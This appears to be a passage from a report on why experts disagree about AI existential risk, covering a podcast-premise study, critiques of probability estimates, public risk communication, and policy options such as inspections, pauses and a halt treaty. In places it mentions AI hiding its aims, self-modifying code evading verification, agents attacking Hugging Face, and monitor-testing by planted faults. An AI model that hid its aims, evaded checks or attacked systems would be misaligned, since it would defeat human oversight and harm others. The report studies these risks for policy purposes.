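Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they wanted demonstrations of dangerous abilities before they would worry. Concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven large mammals to extinction on most continents. They were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Eight weeks of discussion about AI is unlikely to change how much someone trusts theory in general.

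### Premises in podcast interviews

Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. For *Why They Disagree* (revised September 2026), they used language models to analyse nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Its guests include AI researchers and company heads, who often talk for two or three hours.

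Two models separately summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and a third combined their summaries. The models then broke each argument down into a conclusion and the chain of premises supporting it, and added any premise that the speaker had left unstated but seemed to rely on. In this scheme, a premise can be one of five types:

| Type | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
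| Factual | What is or was the case | Existential risks allow no second chance (Yampolskiy) |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually (LeCun) |
| Causal | What leads to what | Good AI systems can be used against rogue ones (LeCun) |
| Definitional | What something counts as | Permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual safety machine (Yampolskiy) |
| Evaluative | What is good, bad or required | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof (the investor Marc Andreessen) |

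Two doctoral students checked the chains from 30 summaries. They found nothing invented, and both accepted 196 of the 200 chains without reservation. This is good evidence that the models can extract arguments from a summary. But the students compared the chains with the summaries rather than the full interviews, and they didn't check the later step, in which the models decided where two speakers disagreed.

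Koçak and colleagues compared 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk with 106 pessimistic ones, which left 9,182 pairs after they removed those by the same speaker. The models classified 7,526 of these pairs (82%) as real conflicts, meaning that one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. In the debate about AI and jobs, the figure was only 37%, so optimists and pessimists there were more often talking about different things. The pairs are much weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they come from only 193 conclusions, but the researchers allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error.

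The models then looked for incompatible premises in each pair and separated *root* disagreements from those that would disappear if the speakers settled a root. If premises of every type were equally controversial, each type's share of the root disagreements would match its share of the premises. Koçak and colleagues found large differences:

| Type | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
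|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | About 5% | About 4% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or the future, and only about a ninth were about values. Koçak and colleagues conclude that research could narrow many of the disputes about causes and that evidence will gradually settle those about the future. They note that the adversarial collaboration also found little moral conflict.

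The five types are less suited to disputes about what counts as good evidence, which were important in the adversarial collaboration. Andreessen, for example, dismisses arguments for existential risk because they make no testable predictions. The models treated this partly as a matter of definition, but the dispute is about whether untestable arguments deserve any weight. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't separate such disputes from disagreements about AI itself.

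The types also don't separate knowledge from control. A causal premise may be about how an AI system behaves or what a safety rule would achieve, and a forecast may be about the technology or whether companies will take precautions. The researchers' list of the main arguments on each side is more informative. The leading pessimistic argument, which 12 speakers made, is that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that leave no room for humans. Another is that technology will outpace human oversight. Optimists most often argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near term, but some argued that designers can leave out the drives that would make AI dangerous. So both sides talk about control, but many optimists think the problem won't arise soon. The split partly resembles Field's two groups of opinions, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable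 agent.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

Koçak and colleagues examine the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose public estimates are at opposite ends of the range. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun concludes that people have exaggerated the catastrophic risks and can manage them through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence.

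The models found seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy and classified three as root disagreements. One of the three is about how quickly AI will become more capable. LeCun expects a series of slightly smarter systems, starting at about the level of a cat, with engineers adding guardrails at each step. He compares this to jet engines, which became safer as engineers refined them over decades. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep learning, to be exposed to malicious people, and eventually to modify themselves.

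The other two roots are about whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun thinks many organisations will build AI, so good systems could be used against any that go rogue. He adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that people can learn from an ordinary cyberattack but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

One source of disagreement is mainly about how the technology will develop, and the other two are about control after something has gone wrong. Evidence could settle the question of pace, because anyone can observe whether capabilities arrive in small steps or large jumps. It is much harder to find out whether good AI systems could defeat a rogue superintelligence, because success against a weak system would prove little about a strong one, and nobody can safely run the test against a strong one.

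The models' analysis may understate the disagreement about control. They classified the dispute about guardrails as a consequence of the dispute about pace, which implies that agreeing about pace would settle it. But Yampolskiy's arguments about verification would apply even if progress were gradual and AI took fifty years to reach human level. He argues that no one can verify a system that rewrites its own code, and that such a system could store parts of its code elsewhere, where a check would miss them.

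The models may also have underestimated how compatible the two conclusions are. Someone could consistently believe both that no one can guarantee permanent safety and that careful development would keep the risk small. LeCun and Yampolskiy clearly disagree, but partly about what standard of safety is good enough. If the models made similar mistakes elsewhere, the share of real conflicts would be below 82%.

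Koçak and colleagues don't assess who is right, and they warn that people's public arguments may differ from their private reasons. The study also doesn't measure how sure the speakers are. LeCun's chain has 15 premises and Yampolskiy's has eight, but the length of an argument doesn't show how confident the speaker is.

### Do the probabilities give false precision?

Some critics think researchers should be much more cautious about giving a probability at all. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two large academic databases in September 2024. They object that many of the papers treat a complex future as calculable, and that the resulting numbers have an "aura" of objectivity that the evidence doesn't justify.

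Bareis and colleagues give the example of a paper that puts a 5% probability on human-level AI within the next few years and assumes that such a system would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. The result depends on one person's guess about timing and an assumption about danger, though it looks like a measurement. They also argue that a number makes its author look like an expert and implies that somebody should act on it.

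Bareis and colleagues also criticise researchers for assuming that AI will become uncontrollable instead of arguing for it. They say many papers take it for granted that more computing power will lead to consciousness, autonomy or superintelligence, and almost none discuss what this would require, such as chips, data centres, investment and political support. An exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits and falling research productivity will slow AI down. Bareis and colleagues suggest that readers ask, for instance, whether a paper expects exponential growth and whether its author has a financial or political interest in drawing attention to AI.

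Answering the criticism of unsupported assumptions could improve estimates of both controllability and danger. Powerful AI needs scarce chips and large data centres, so a shortage could delay it, and governments could enforce a pause by controlling the supply. A paper that leaves out these hardware needs may therefore exaggerate how fast AI will develop and overlook one of the main ways to control it.

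But the review doesn't show that the premise of uncontrollable AI is false. Some researchers do argue for it at length, including in attempted proofs that control is impossible, though those proofs establish less than their authors claim. Bareis and colleagues also give hardly any counts, describing findings with words such as "many" and "almost no", so readers can't tell how common each fault is. They acknowledge that their databases miss some views and suspect that many critics publish elsewhere.

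They also make a judgement about likelihood when they conclude that out-of-control AI is closer to a speculative worry than to a plausible future that policymakers must prioritise. They are right that attention to distant dangers may distract from present harms, such as the concentration of power in a few companies. But anyone who prioritises present harms for this reason is still relying on a view of how likely the distant danger is, and that view is harder to check without a number.

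Policymakers can't avoid such judgements, because they must decide what to do about risks before anyone understands them well. A government that waits for reliable probabilities has chosen to do nothing in the meantime, which may or may not be wise. The better remedy for false precision is to report how weak the evidence is along with the number. Lohn's proposed triplets are one way to do this, and he expects that answering the extra questions will force analysts to confront the sources of their uncertainty.

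Bareis and colleagues studied how researchers write about existential risk, but didn't ask them how unsure they were of their probabilities or how far they thought people could control AI. A researcher who wrote "5%" in one of the 81 papers might privately have considered it a rough guess, and might have believed that a modest safety effort would remove most of the risk.

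## Telling the public about probability, uncertainty and control

People who hear on the news that an expert gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe may think someone has measured the risk. Many percentages in the news, such as the unemployment rate, do come from counting things, and a p(doom) estimate looks the same in a headline. Hinton has called such numbers wild guesses, but more people hear the numbers than the warning. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers complained about the use of "speculative poll results" for the same reason.

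The listener may also think the 10% is fixed, like the odds on a die. If the expert raises her estimate to 20% a year later because she has learned something new, the listener may wrongly conclude that her first estimate was a mistake.

Or the listener may conclude that nothing can be done. "A 10% chance that AI will wipe us out" sounds like "a 10% chance of rain", and nobody can prevent rain. At the US Senate hearings analysed in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), industry witnesses often suggested that AI development was unavoidable too. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and the paper attributes his remark to a belief that technology is inevitable. But he may only have been predicting what companies and governments would do, without judging whether a pause would work.

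Fear of losing control doesn't always make people give up. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were more likely to think regulation was insufficient. This is only a correlation. Researchers also don't seem to have tested how often a figure like "10%", given without explanation, leads listeners to any of these conclusions.

### Admitting uncertainty

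Experts may leave out their uncertainty because they expect that stating it would reduce the public's trust in them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether it does in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read instead that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it could be "somewhat higher or lower". This vague caveat reduced trust in the number by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the range had no clear effect.

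Across the four online experiments, the caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, while the range reduced it by 0.15. Trust in the source of the number fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the caveat and hardly changed with the range. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the rate seem less certain, but didn't measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians.

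A range shows how wrong a number might be, whereas people told only that it could be "somewhat higher or lower" have to guess by how much. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that this precision makes admitting uncertainty look less like incompetence, though they didn't test this.

Small differences in wording also mattered. In the third experiment, people trusted the number less when a range replaced the estimate, but not when the range appeared beside it. The word "estimated" on its own didn't make people think the number was uncertain. So an expert who says "an estimated 10%" probably hasn't conveyed her uncertainty to the public. She would do better to say "10%, but it could be anywhere from 2% to 40%".

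Listeners may still miss how wide the range is. When the researchers doubled the width of the range around the unemployment figure, people didn't see the figure as clearly less certain. If listeners treated AI forecasts the same way, they would hardly distinguish an expert whose range was 6–14% from one whose range was 0.2–27%. They might judge the width better when it is given in percentages, because few people know whether 70,000 is a large error in a count of the unemployed.

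These experiments were about present or past facts, whereas a p(doom) is a forecast. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested estimates of both the present and the future in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. In the spring of 2020 they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some participants also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others a vague caveat. In a second study, 2,309 people in Britain read estimates of either current or future deaths from the disease. Ranges had little effect on trust, even when the numbers were about the future, while caveats could reduce trust in both the numbers and their source.

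Other studies have had different results. Kerr and colleagues mention one in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths reported less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. In another, warning people that an estimate of Britain's GDP would probably be revised had no effect on their trust in its source.

In its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments, AI Impacts concludes that it is fine to express uncertainty numerically when talking to the public. This is probably right about ranges. But Kerr and colleagues distinguish *direct* uncertainty, about a number itself, from *indirect* uncertainty, about the quality of the evidence behind it, and they tested only the direct kind. Much of the uncertainty about AI is indirect. The answers to Lohn's additional questions for experts would mostly reveal this kind, and it is unclear how the public would react to hearing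 that an estimate rests on very little evidence.

Some loss of trust in the number would be appropriate, because a p(doom) deserves less trust than an unemployment rate. The harder task is to say how weak the evidence is without making the expert look careless or dishonest.

### Fear and the belief that a response works

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the *extended parallel process model* to explain why some *fear appeals* (deliberately frightening messages) change what people do and others don't.

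In Witte's model, people first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message, as *A Tailored Motivational Messages Library* explains. If it worries them enough, they then judge whether the recommended response works and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to reduce the danger, but those who doubt one or the other try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the message exaggerates. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers warned about using their phones. Those who feel able to stop will do so, while others may persuade themselves that they can text and drive safely.

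The statement "AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone" describes a threat without saying what people can do about it. Ordinary people can't make an AI system safer, but they can vote or write to a politician. According to the model, they will do so only if they think a policy would reduce the risk and that their support would help get it adopted. An expert can address the first belief by giving the avoidable risk. Expert B, who expects an effort to reduce the risk from 19% to 1%, can honestly offer the public far more encouragement than Expert A, who expects it to fall from 11% to 9%.

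There is good evidence that it helps to tell people how to deal with a threat. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a general consensus on this, supported by three meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of many others).

The evidence that fear backfires without such advice is weaker. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Fear appeals that told people a response would work, or that they could carry it out, had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 standard deviations against 0.21). But the others still had some effect and, contrary to Witte's prediction, the researchers found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok had reached a conclusion closer to Witte's. They included only experiments that varied both the threat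 and the efficacy of the response and then measured behaviour. A greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. These experiments test Witte's model more directly, but few met the criteria.

Frightening people also doesn't guarantee that they will act. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* combined 13 experiments involving 3,044 people. The threatening messages made people much more afraid but had no significant effect on how they drove. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. The only one of the studies to measure behaviour found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

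Most of this research is about things people can do to protect themselves, such as getting vaccinated. Protection from an AI catastrophe would depend on companies and governments, so the results may not apply there.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Messages about AI catastrophe can make people somewhat more worried. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news items about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or read nothing. The items about existential risks raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as misinformation. The experiments did not vary whether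 participants read about a remedy.

Campaigners have compared topics instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs ranked highest and those about existential risk lowest. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to imagine unprecedented dangers, but their survey didn't test these explanations. The ranking also doesn't measure whether messages change minds, and even the lowest-ranked one might.

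Their survey took place in October 2025, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held before and after the details of the attack became widely known. In July, the firm's script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August, the script described the attack instead, and participants found catastrophe much more plausible. The comparison wasn't an experiment, because different people attended each round and the firm also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging in the second version that the risk sounded like science fiction.

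In the July groups, people supported six specific policies, including an off switch for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. So people may not need to be frightened to support a remedy. But some doubted that the remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to flout the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself. Under Witte's model, these would count as doubts about efficacy, which more frightening messages would not address.

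*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an unpublished University of Oxford master's dissertation by its author, Johanna, which is the study that comes closest to varying whether a message offers a remedy. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles said AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control, but the hopeful and mixed ones also described promising efforts to reduce the risk.

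The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read nothing. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could easily have been due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article tended to think that regulation would be more effective, which fits Witte's model. The frightening article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support one.

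Johanna advises caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, and the articles differed in tone and credibility as well as in their coverage of remedies. Her results therefore can't show how adding a remedy changes the effect of an otherwise identical warning.

Other studies leave the same gap. Field's reading experiment didn't vary whether it offered readers a remedy. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) varied whether a company had safeguards, but asked people whether they would support building an AI system that they believed had experiences of its own. After the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied, 96% of respondents agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority. High estimates of the risk evidently hadn't made them indifferent to it, but people who attend such an event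 may be unusually willing to act.

No published experiment seems to have given everyone the same probability of an AI catastrophe and told only some of them how far an effort to prevent it would reduce that probability. Researchers could easily run one. They could tell everyone that an expert puts the risk at 10%, give a random half the expert's range, and independently give a random half her estimates of the risk with and without the effort. They could then measure what people think the expert meant, how far they trust her, and whether they write to a politician when given the chance.

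### Hinton's estimate, rewritten

According to *Should we build ASI?*, Hinton said there was "somewhere between 10% and 20% chance that it will wipe us out". The range might reflect his uncertainty, or it might just be a rough way to say 15%. His independent impression was above 50%, so his uncertainty may well be wider than the range suggests. It is also unclear from this statement how much people could change that chance.

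A fuller version might read:

> My best guess is a 15% chance that AI wipes us out this century. That's a judgement, not a measurement, and a year of good research could move it to as little as 3% or as much as 50%. I'd say 5% if governments made companies get an independent inspector's approval before training more powerful systems, and 25% if they didn't.

Hinton supplied only the 10–20% range and the admission that it is a judgement. The 15% is the middle of his range, and the time limit, the remedy and the other numbers are placeholders that he would have to replace with his own. On these numbers, inspections would cut the risk from 25% to 5%, so the avoidable risk is 20 percentage points. The overall figure of 15% implies that he thinks inspections are as likely to happen as not. As in the lottery question, the difference between the 5% and the 25% should reflect only the effect of inspections.

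The wording is based on the experiments where possible, so it gives both the best guess and the range. It includes a specific remedy because the conservatives in Engagious' groups were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation".

### Complexity, complacency and delay

The rewritten statement has five percentages, and many listeners would remember only one. They might also confuse the 3–50%, which shows how far the estimate could move, with the 5% and 25%, which show what inspections would change. Hearing the 25% might also make the 5% hard to believe. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), which reports an experiment on climate messages for American parents, tentatively suggests that presenting several contrasting futures in one message can similarly make the good one seem less feasible.

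This is a good reason to test and shorten the statement, but not to go back to a number on its own. A headline could read "15% risk of extinction, or 5% with strict inspections", and the article could give the range. The headline would omit the uncertainty, but voters would at least learn that the risk depends partly on something they can support.

Complacency is a more serious worry. People who felt hopeful in Johanna's study were less likely to support a pause. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,142 people in which a positive account of AI's effects on the environment reduced support for regulating AI. But being told that AI is good for the environment is quite different from being told that a danger will shrink if governments act. The rewritten statement puts the risk at 5% if governments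 act and 25% if they don't, so listeners have little reason to relax unless they hear only the first figure.

Experts also shouldn't promise more control than they expect just to keep people motivated. Expert A would have to say that an effort would make little difference. Witte's model predicts that this would make some listeners avoid the subject, but a more hopeful answer would misrepresent A's view.

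Emphasizing how little experts know can help people who want to delay action. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and cigarette makers spent decades insisting that the science was unsettled. An AI company could likewise quote the 3% from the rewritten statement and say that governments should wait for better evidence. A range makes this a little harder than a vague admission of ignorance does, because others can respond by quoting the 50%.

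Uncertainty is also a poor reason to ignore a risk when the possible harm is enormous. *Big bang, low bar* argues this against critics who dismiss an AI catastrophe as hypothetical. The worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it, so even a 3% chance of human extinction would be far too high to ignore.

Hiding uncertainty can damage trust later. In an experiment reported in 2022 by Eleonore Batteux and colleagues, people read announcements about COVID-19 vaccines and then learned something that contradicted the announcements. Trust in the government fell among those who had read a confident announcement, but held up better among those who had read an uncertain one. An expert who says "10%" without a range and later changes it to 30% could lose trust in the same way, and would give opponents a reason to dismiss the new number.

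## What each combination of judgements implies for policy

Two ministers who both put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% could reasonably choose opposite policies if they disagree about what a control effort would achieve.

### Three options for Experts A and B

Experts A and B both put the risk of losing control of advanced AI at 10%, but A expects a control effort to cut the risk from 11% to 9%, while B expects a cut from 19% to 1%. The government decides whether to make that effort, so it can ignore how likely the experts think one is.

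Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 points and the government has three options. It can let companies build advanced AI without a control effort, which costs nothing in advance. It can require an effort, which costs 5 points in inspections and delays. Or it can stop anyone from building advanced AI, which costs 8 points in lost benefits but removes the risk. The table shows the expected loss from each option, including its cost:

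| Option | If A is right | If B is right | If each is equally likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build without an effort | 11 | 19 | 15 |
| Build with an effort | 9 + 5 = 14 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10 |
| Do not build | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Compared with building without an effort, A gains 3 points by not building and loses 3 by building with one. B gains 11 points by not building and 13 by building with an effort. A would therefore tell the government to stop, and B would tell it to build carefully.

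The losses are invented, and the recommendations depend heavily on them. If the loss from not building were 12 points instead of 8, A would recommend building without an effort. So an expert who thinks AI is hard to control might want to stop or continue, depending on how valuable they think AI is. If the loss from not building were less than 6 points, B would recommend stopping too.

People disagree about how much harm a halt would do as much as they do about the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he thinks a long halt would lead to many preventable deaths. But someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent might judge a ten-year halt to be only as bad as adding a tiny fraction of a percentage point to the risk of extinction.

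### A planner who doesn't know whom to believe

If a planner thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, her best option is not to build. That gains 7 points over building without an effort, while making the effort gains only 5. She would have to be more than 75% confident in B to prefer the effort, because the effort turns out badly if A is right.

She could do better by finding out who is right before she chooses. If A is right, she won't build and will lose 8 points. If B is right, she will make the effort and lose 6. Her expected loss is therefore 7 points, which is 8 less than if she built without an effort. She could gain 7 of those 8 points without the information, so it is worth 1 point to her. A real study would be worth less because it would leave some doubt.

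The study has to be about control, because A and B already agree on the overall probability.

Waiting for the study can be dangerous, because a catastrophe could happen before the results arrive if companies go on building without an effort. The planner expects to lose 7 points if she can choose after the study and 8 if she stops now, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe during the study is below about 1.1%. If the 15% risk were spread evenly over 25 years, the study would have to take less than two years.

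Waiting can also remove options without any visible disaster. A company might train a system that hides its aims, or sell so many chips around the world that nobody could enforce a halt later.

The planner might do even better by stopping companies from building while the study runs, then letting them build with an effort if B proves right. If a permanent halt loses 8 points, a two-year halt would probably lose much less. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made a similar point in 1974 about building on wild land. People can build later but can't easily undo what they build, so it is worth giving up something to keep the choice open. This argument works for AI only if the government could both enforce a temporary halt and end it.

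### What the four combinations favour

An expert can be more or less sure about the risk, and can think it more or less controllable. Each combination favours a different kind of policy:

| | People can do a lot to control the risk | People can do little to control the risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The expert is fairly sure** | Safeguards that the expert trusts | Restraint, if the risk outweighs the benefits of AI |
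| **The expert is very unsure** | Adaptive rules, which require safeguards now and change as evidence comes in | Research into the danger and into new ways to control it, with a temporary halt if the results might come too late |

An expert who is sure that inspections work has no reason to delay recommending them until more studies are done. An expert who expects inspections to work but is very unsure should want a rule with a built-in test. For example, inspectors could plant faults in a company's AI systems and let the company train larger systems only while its monitors caught at least 95% of the faults.

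If an expert is sure that control efforts would achieve little, spending money on them is mostly a waste. The choice is then between not building advanced AI and accepting the risk. Either way, it might still make sense to prepare for damage, for instance by keeping hospitals able to run without computers.

Research is most useful to an expert who is very unsure and knows of no effective safeguard, because it might lead to one. In 2003 the ecologists Garry Peterson, Graeme Cumming and Stephen Carpenter sorted methods of managing nature by the same two questions. They recommended *scenario planning* for managers who were uncertain and had little control. This means imagining several different futures and looking for plans that would do reasonably well in all of them.

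The grid is only a rough guide, because it leaves out the size of the risk and the cost of each policy. It also doesn't clearly cover the planner, who doesn't know whether the risk is controllable. Given the figures above, she should wait to build until she finds out.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting the *evidence dilemma*. A government may impose rules that prove useless or unnecessary if it acts on limited evidence, but waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

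The two mistakes can differ greatly in size. If the planner stops companies from building and B turns out to be right, she loses 2 points more than she needed to, but if she lets them build while she waits, she could lose all 100.

The dilemma is also less stark because some rules produce evidence. In 2025 the computer scientists Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued that governments that want evidence-based AI policy should start with rules that help people identify and study the risks. A duty to report accidents imposes little burden and is useful whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. But it wouldn't help much if the first serious accident were irreversible.

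David Collingridge described a related problem, now called *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, early motorists could not foresee how much traffic cars would bring, and later planners had to deal with cities built around cars.

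For AI, the Collingridge dilemma implies that uncertainty and controllability may fall together. Experts might become much surer of how dangerous AI is just as people lose the ability to do anything about it. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that let people discover and correct mistakes easily.

However, control doesn't always get harder with time. By the 1980s, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world. Governments still agreed to phase them out from 1987 onwards, helped by the development of substitutes. AI could also become easier to control for a while, because researchers need reasonably capable systems to study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense for this reason. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time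 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments have accepted some form of the *precautionary principle* as an answer to these dilemmas. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage.

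This version of the principle gives little guidance on what to do. A and B could both accept it and still disagree about which measures are cost-effective. B thinks a control effort would remove 18 points of risk for 5 points, while A thinks it would remove only 2. The principle rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but an expert still has to judge how well the measures would work.

A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. This would rule out building advanced AI, at least for now. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this version forbids everything, because regulation creates risks too. Banning a new medicine, for instance, protects patients from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease it treats.

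Suppose the planner judges each option by the worst result she considers possible. Building without an effort could lose 19 points, building with one could lose 14, and not building loses 8, so she doesn't build. But if the loss from not building were uncertain and could be as high as 20 points, the same rule would lead her to build with an effort.

Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which people should pay special attention to the worst outcomes when they can't estimate the probabilities, while also weighing the downsides of precautions. This principle seems to fit loss of control of AI well. People who accept it could still disagree about whether a halt would bring dangers of its own, such as a secret project in another country.

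### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most restrictive detailed proposal. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. People could still use existing models, but nobody could train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve and monitor any training that used more than 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

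To enforce the limits, governments would track down AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites. They would also ban some research, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without being monitored.

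Scher and colleagues start from the claim that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. A and B could both agree with this, but B would ask for inspections instead of a halt. The case for a halt also requires the premise that safeguards would leave too much risk. Scher and colleagues accept this premise, and say that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. They also point out that governments insist on strict precautions against much smaller risks, such as nuclear accidents. But most governments with nuclear power stations make them safe enough to run instead of banning them, so the comparison supports B at least as well as A.

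Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about technical control and much more optimistic about political control. They think governments could verify a halt, because training advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. They also think it's hard to know how long researchers would need to solve alignment, so governments should prepare for a long halt and shorten it if the problem proves easier. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

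They reject the idea of waiting and pausing later, for reasons close to Collingridge's. Nobody can predict reliably when AI will become dangerous, and more chips and secret data centres would make a later halt harder to verify. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, a halt would also require controls on how people used it, which would be much more intrusive than controls on training.

They admit that the political will doesn't yet exist, that the agreement might fail, and that governments could abuse the surveillance it requires. But they argue that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control superintelligence. Since they doubt that anyone could control it, they aim this argument mainly at readers who are more optimistic about alignment.

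### Preparing to slow down

Other people want governments to be able to slow AI development without necessarily doing so now. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow down (Nolan, 2026). Willison (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The blogger thezvi supports the request and stresses that the signatories were asking for preparations, not a change of pace (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

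Someone could sign the statement without knowing how dangerous AI is. They would only need to think that people might later have good reason to slow down and couldn't do so with today's tools. A way to stop companies from building would be worth up to 2 points to the planner. Without it, her best option would be to make the effort, with an expected loss of 10 points, and with it her expected loss would be 8.

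But the tools are useful only if somebody is willing to use them, and the request does not specify what evidence should trigger a slowdown. If signatories disagree about that, they may not find out until a decision is urgent.

Amodei went further in September, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He called for companies to improve AI more slowly, though not to halt training. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. He also proposed that democratic countries and their companies coordinate on safety standards and limits, and seek agreement with authoritarian governments where possible. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to work on alignment.

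Amodei's position is close to B's, because he thinks people can remove most of the danger. In a November follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. He thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

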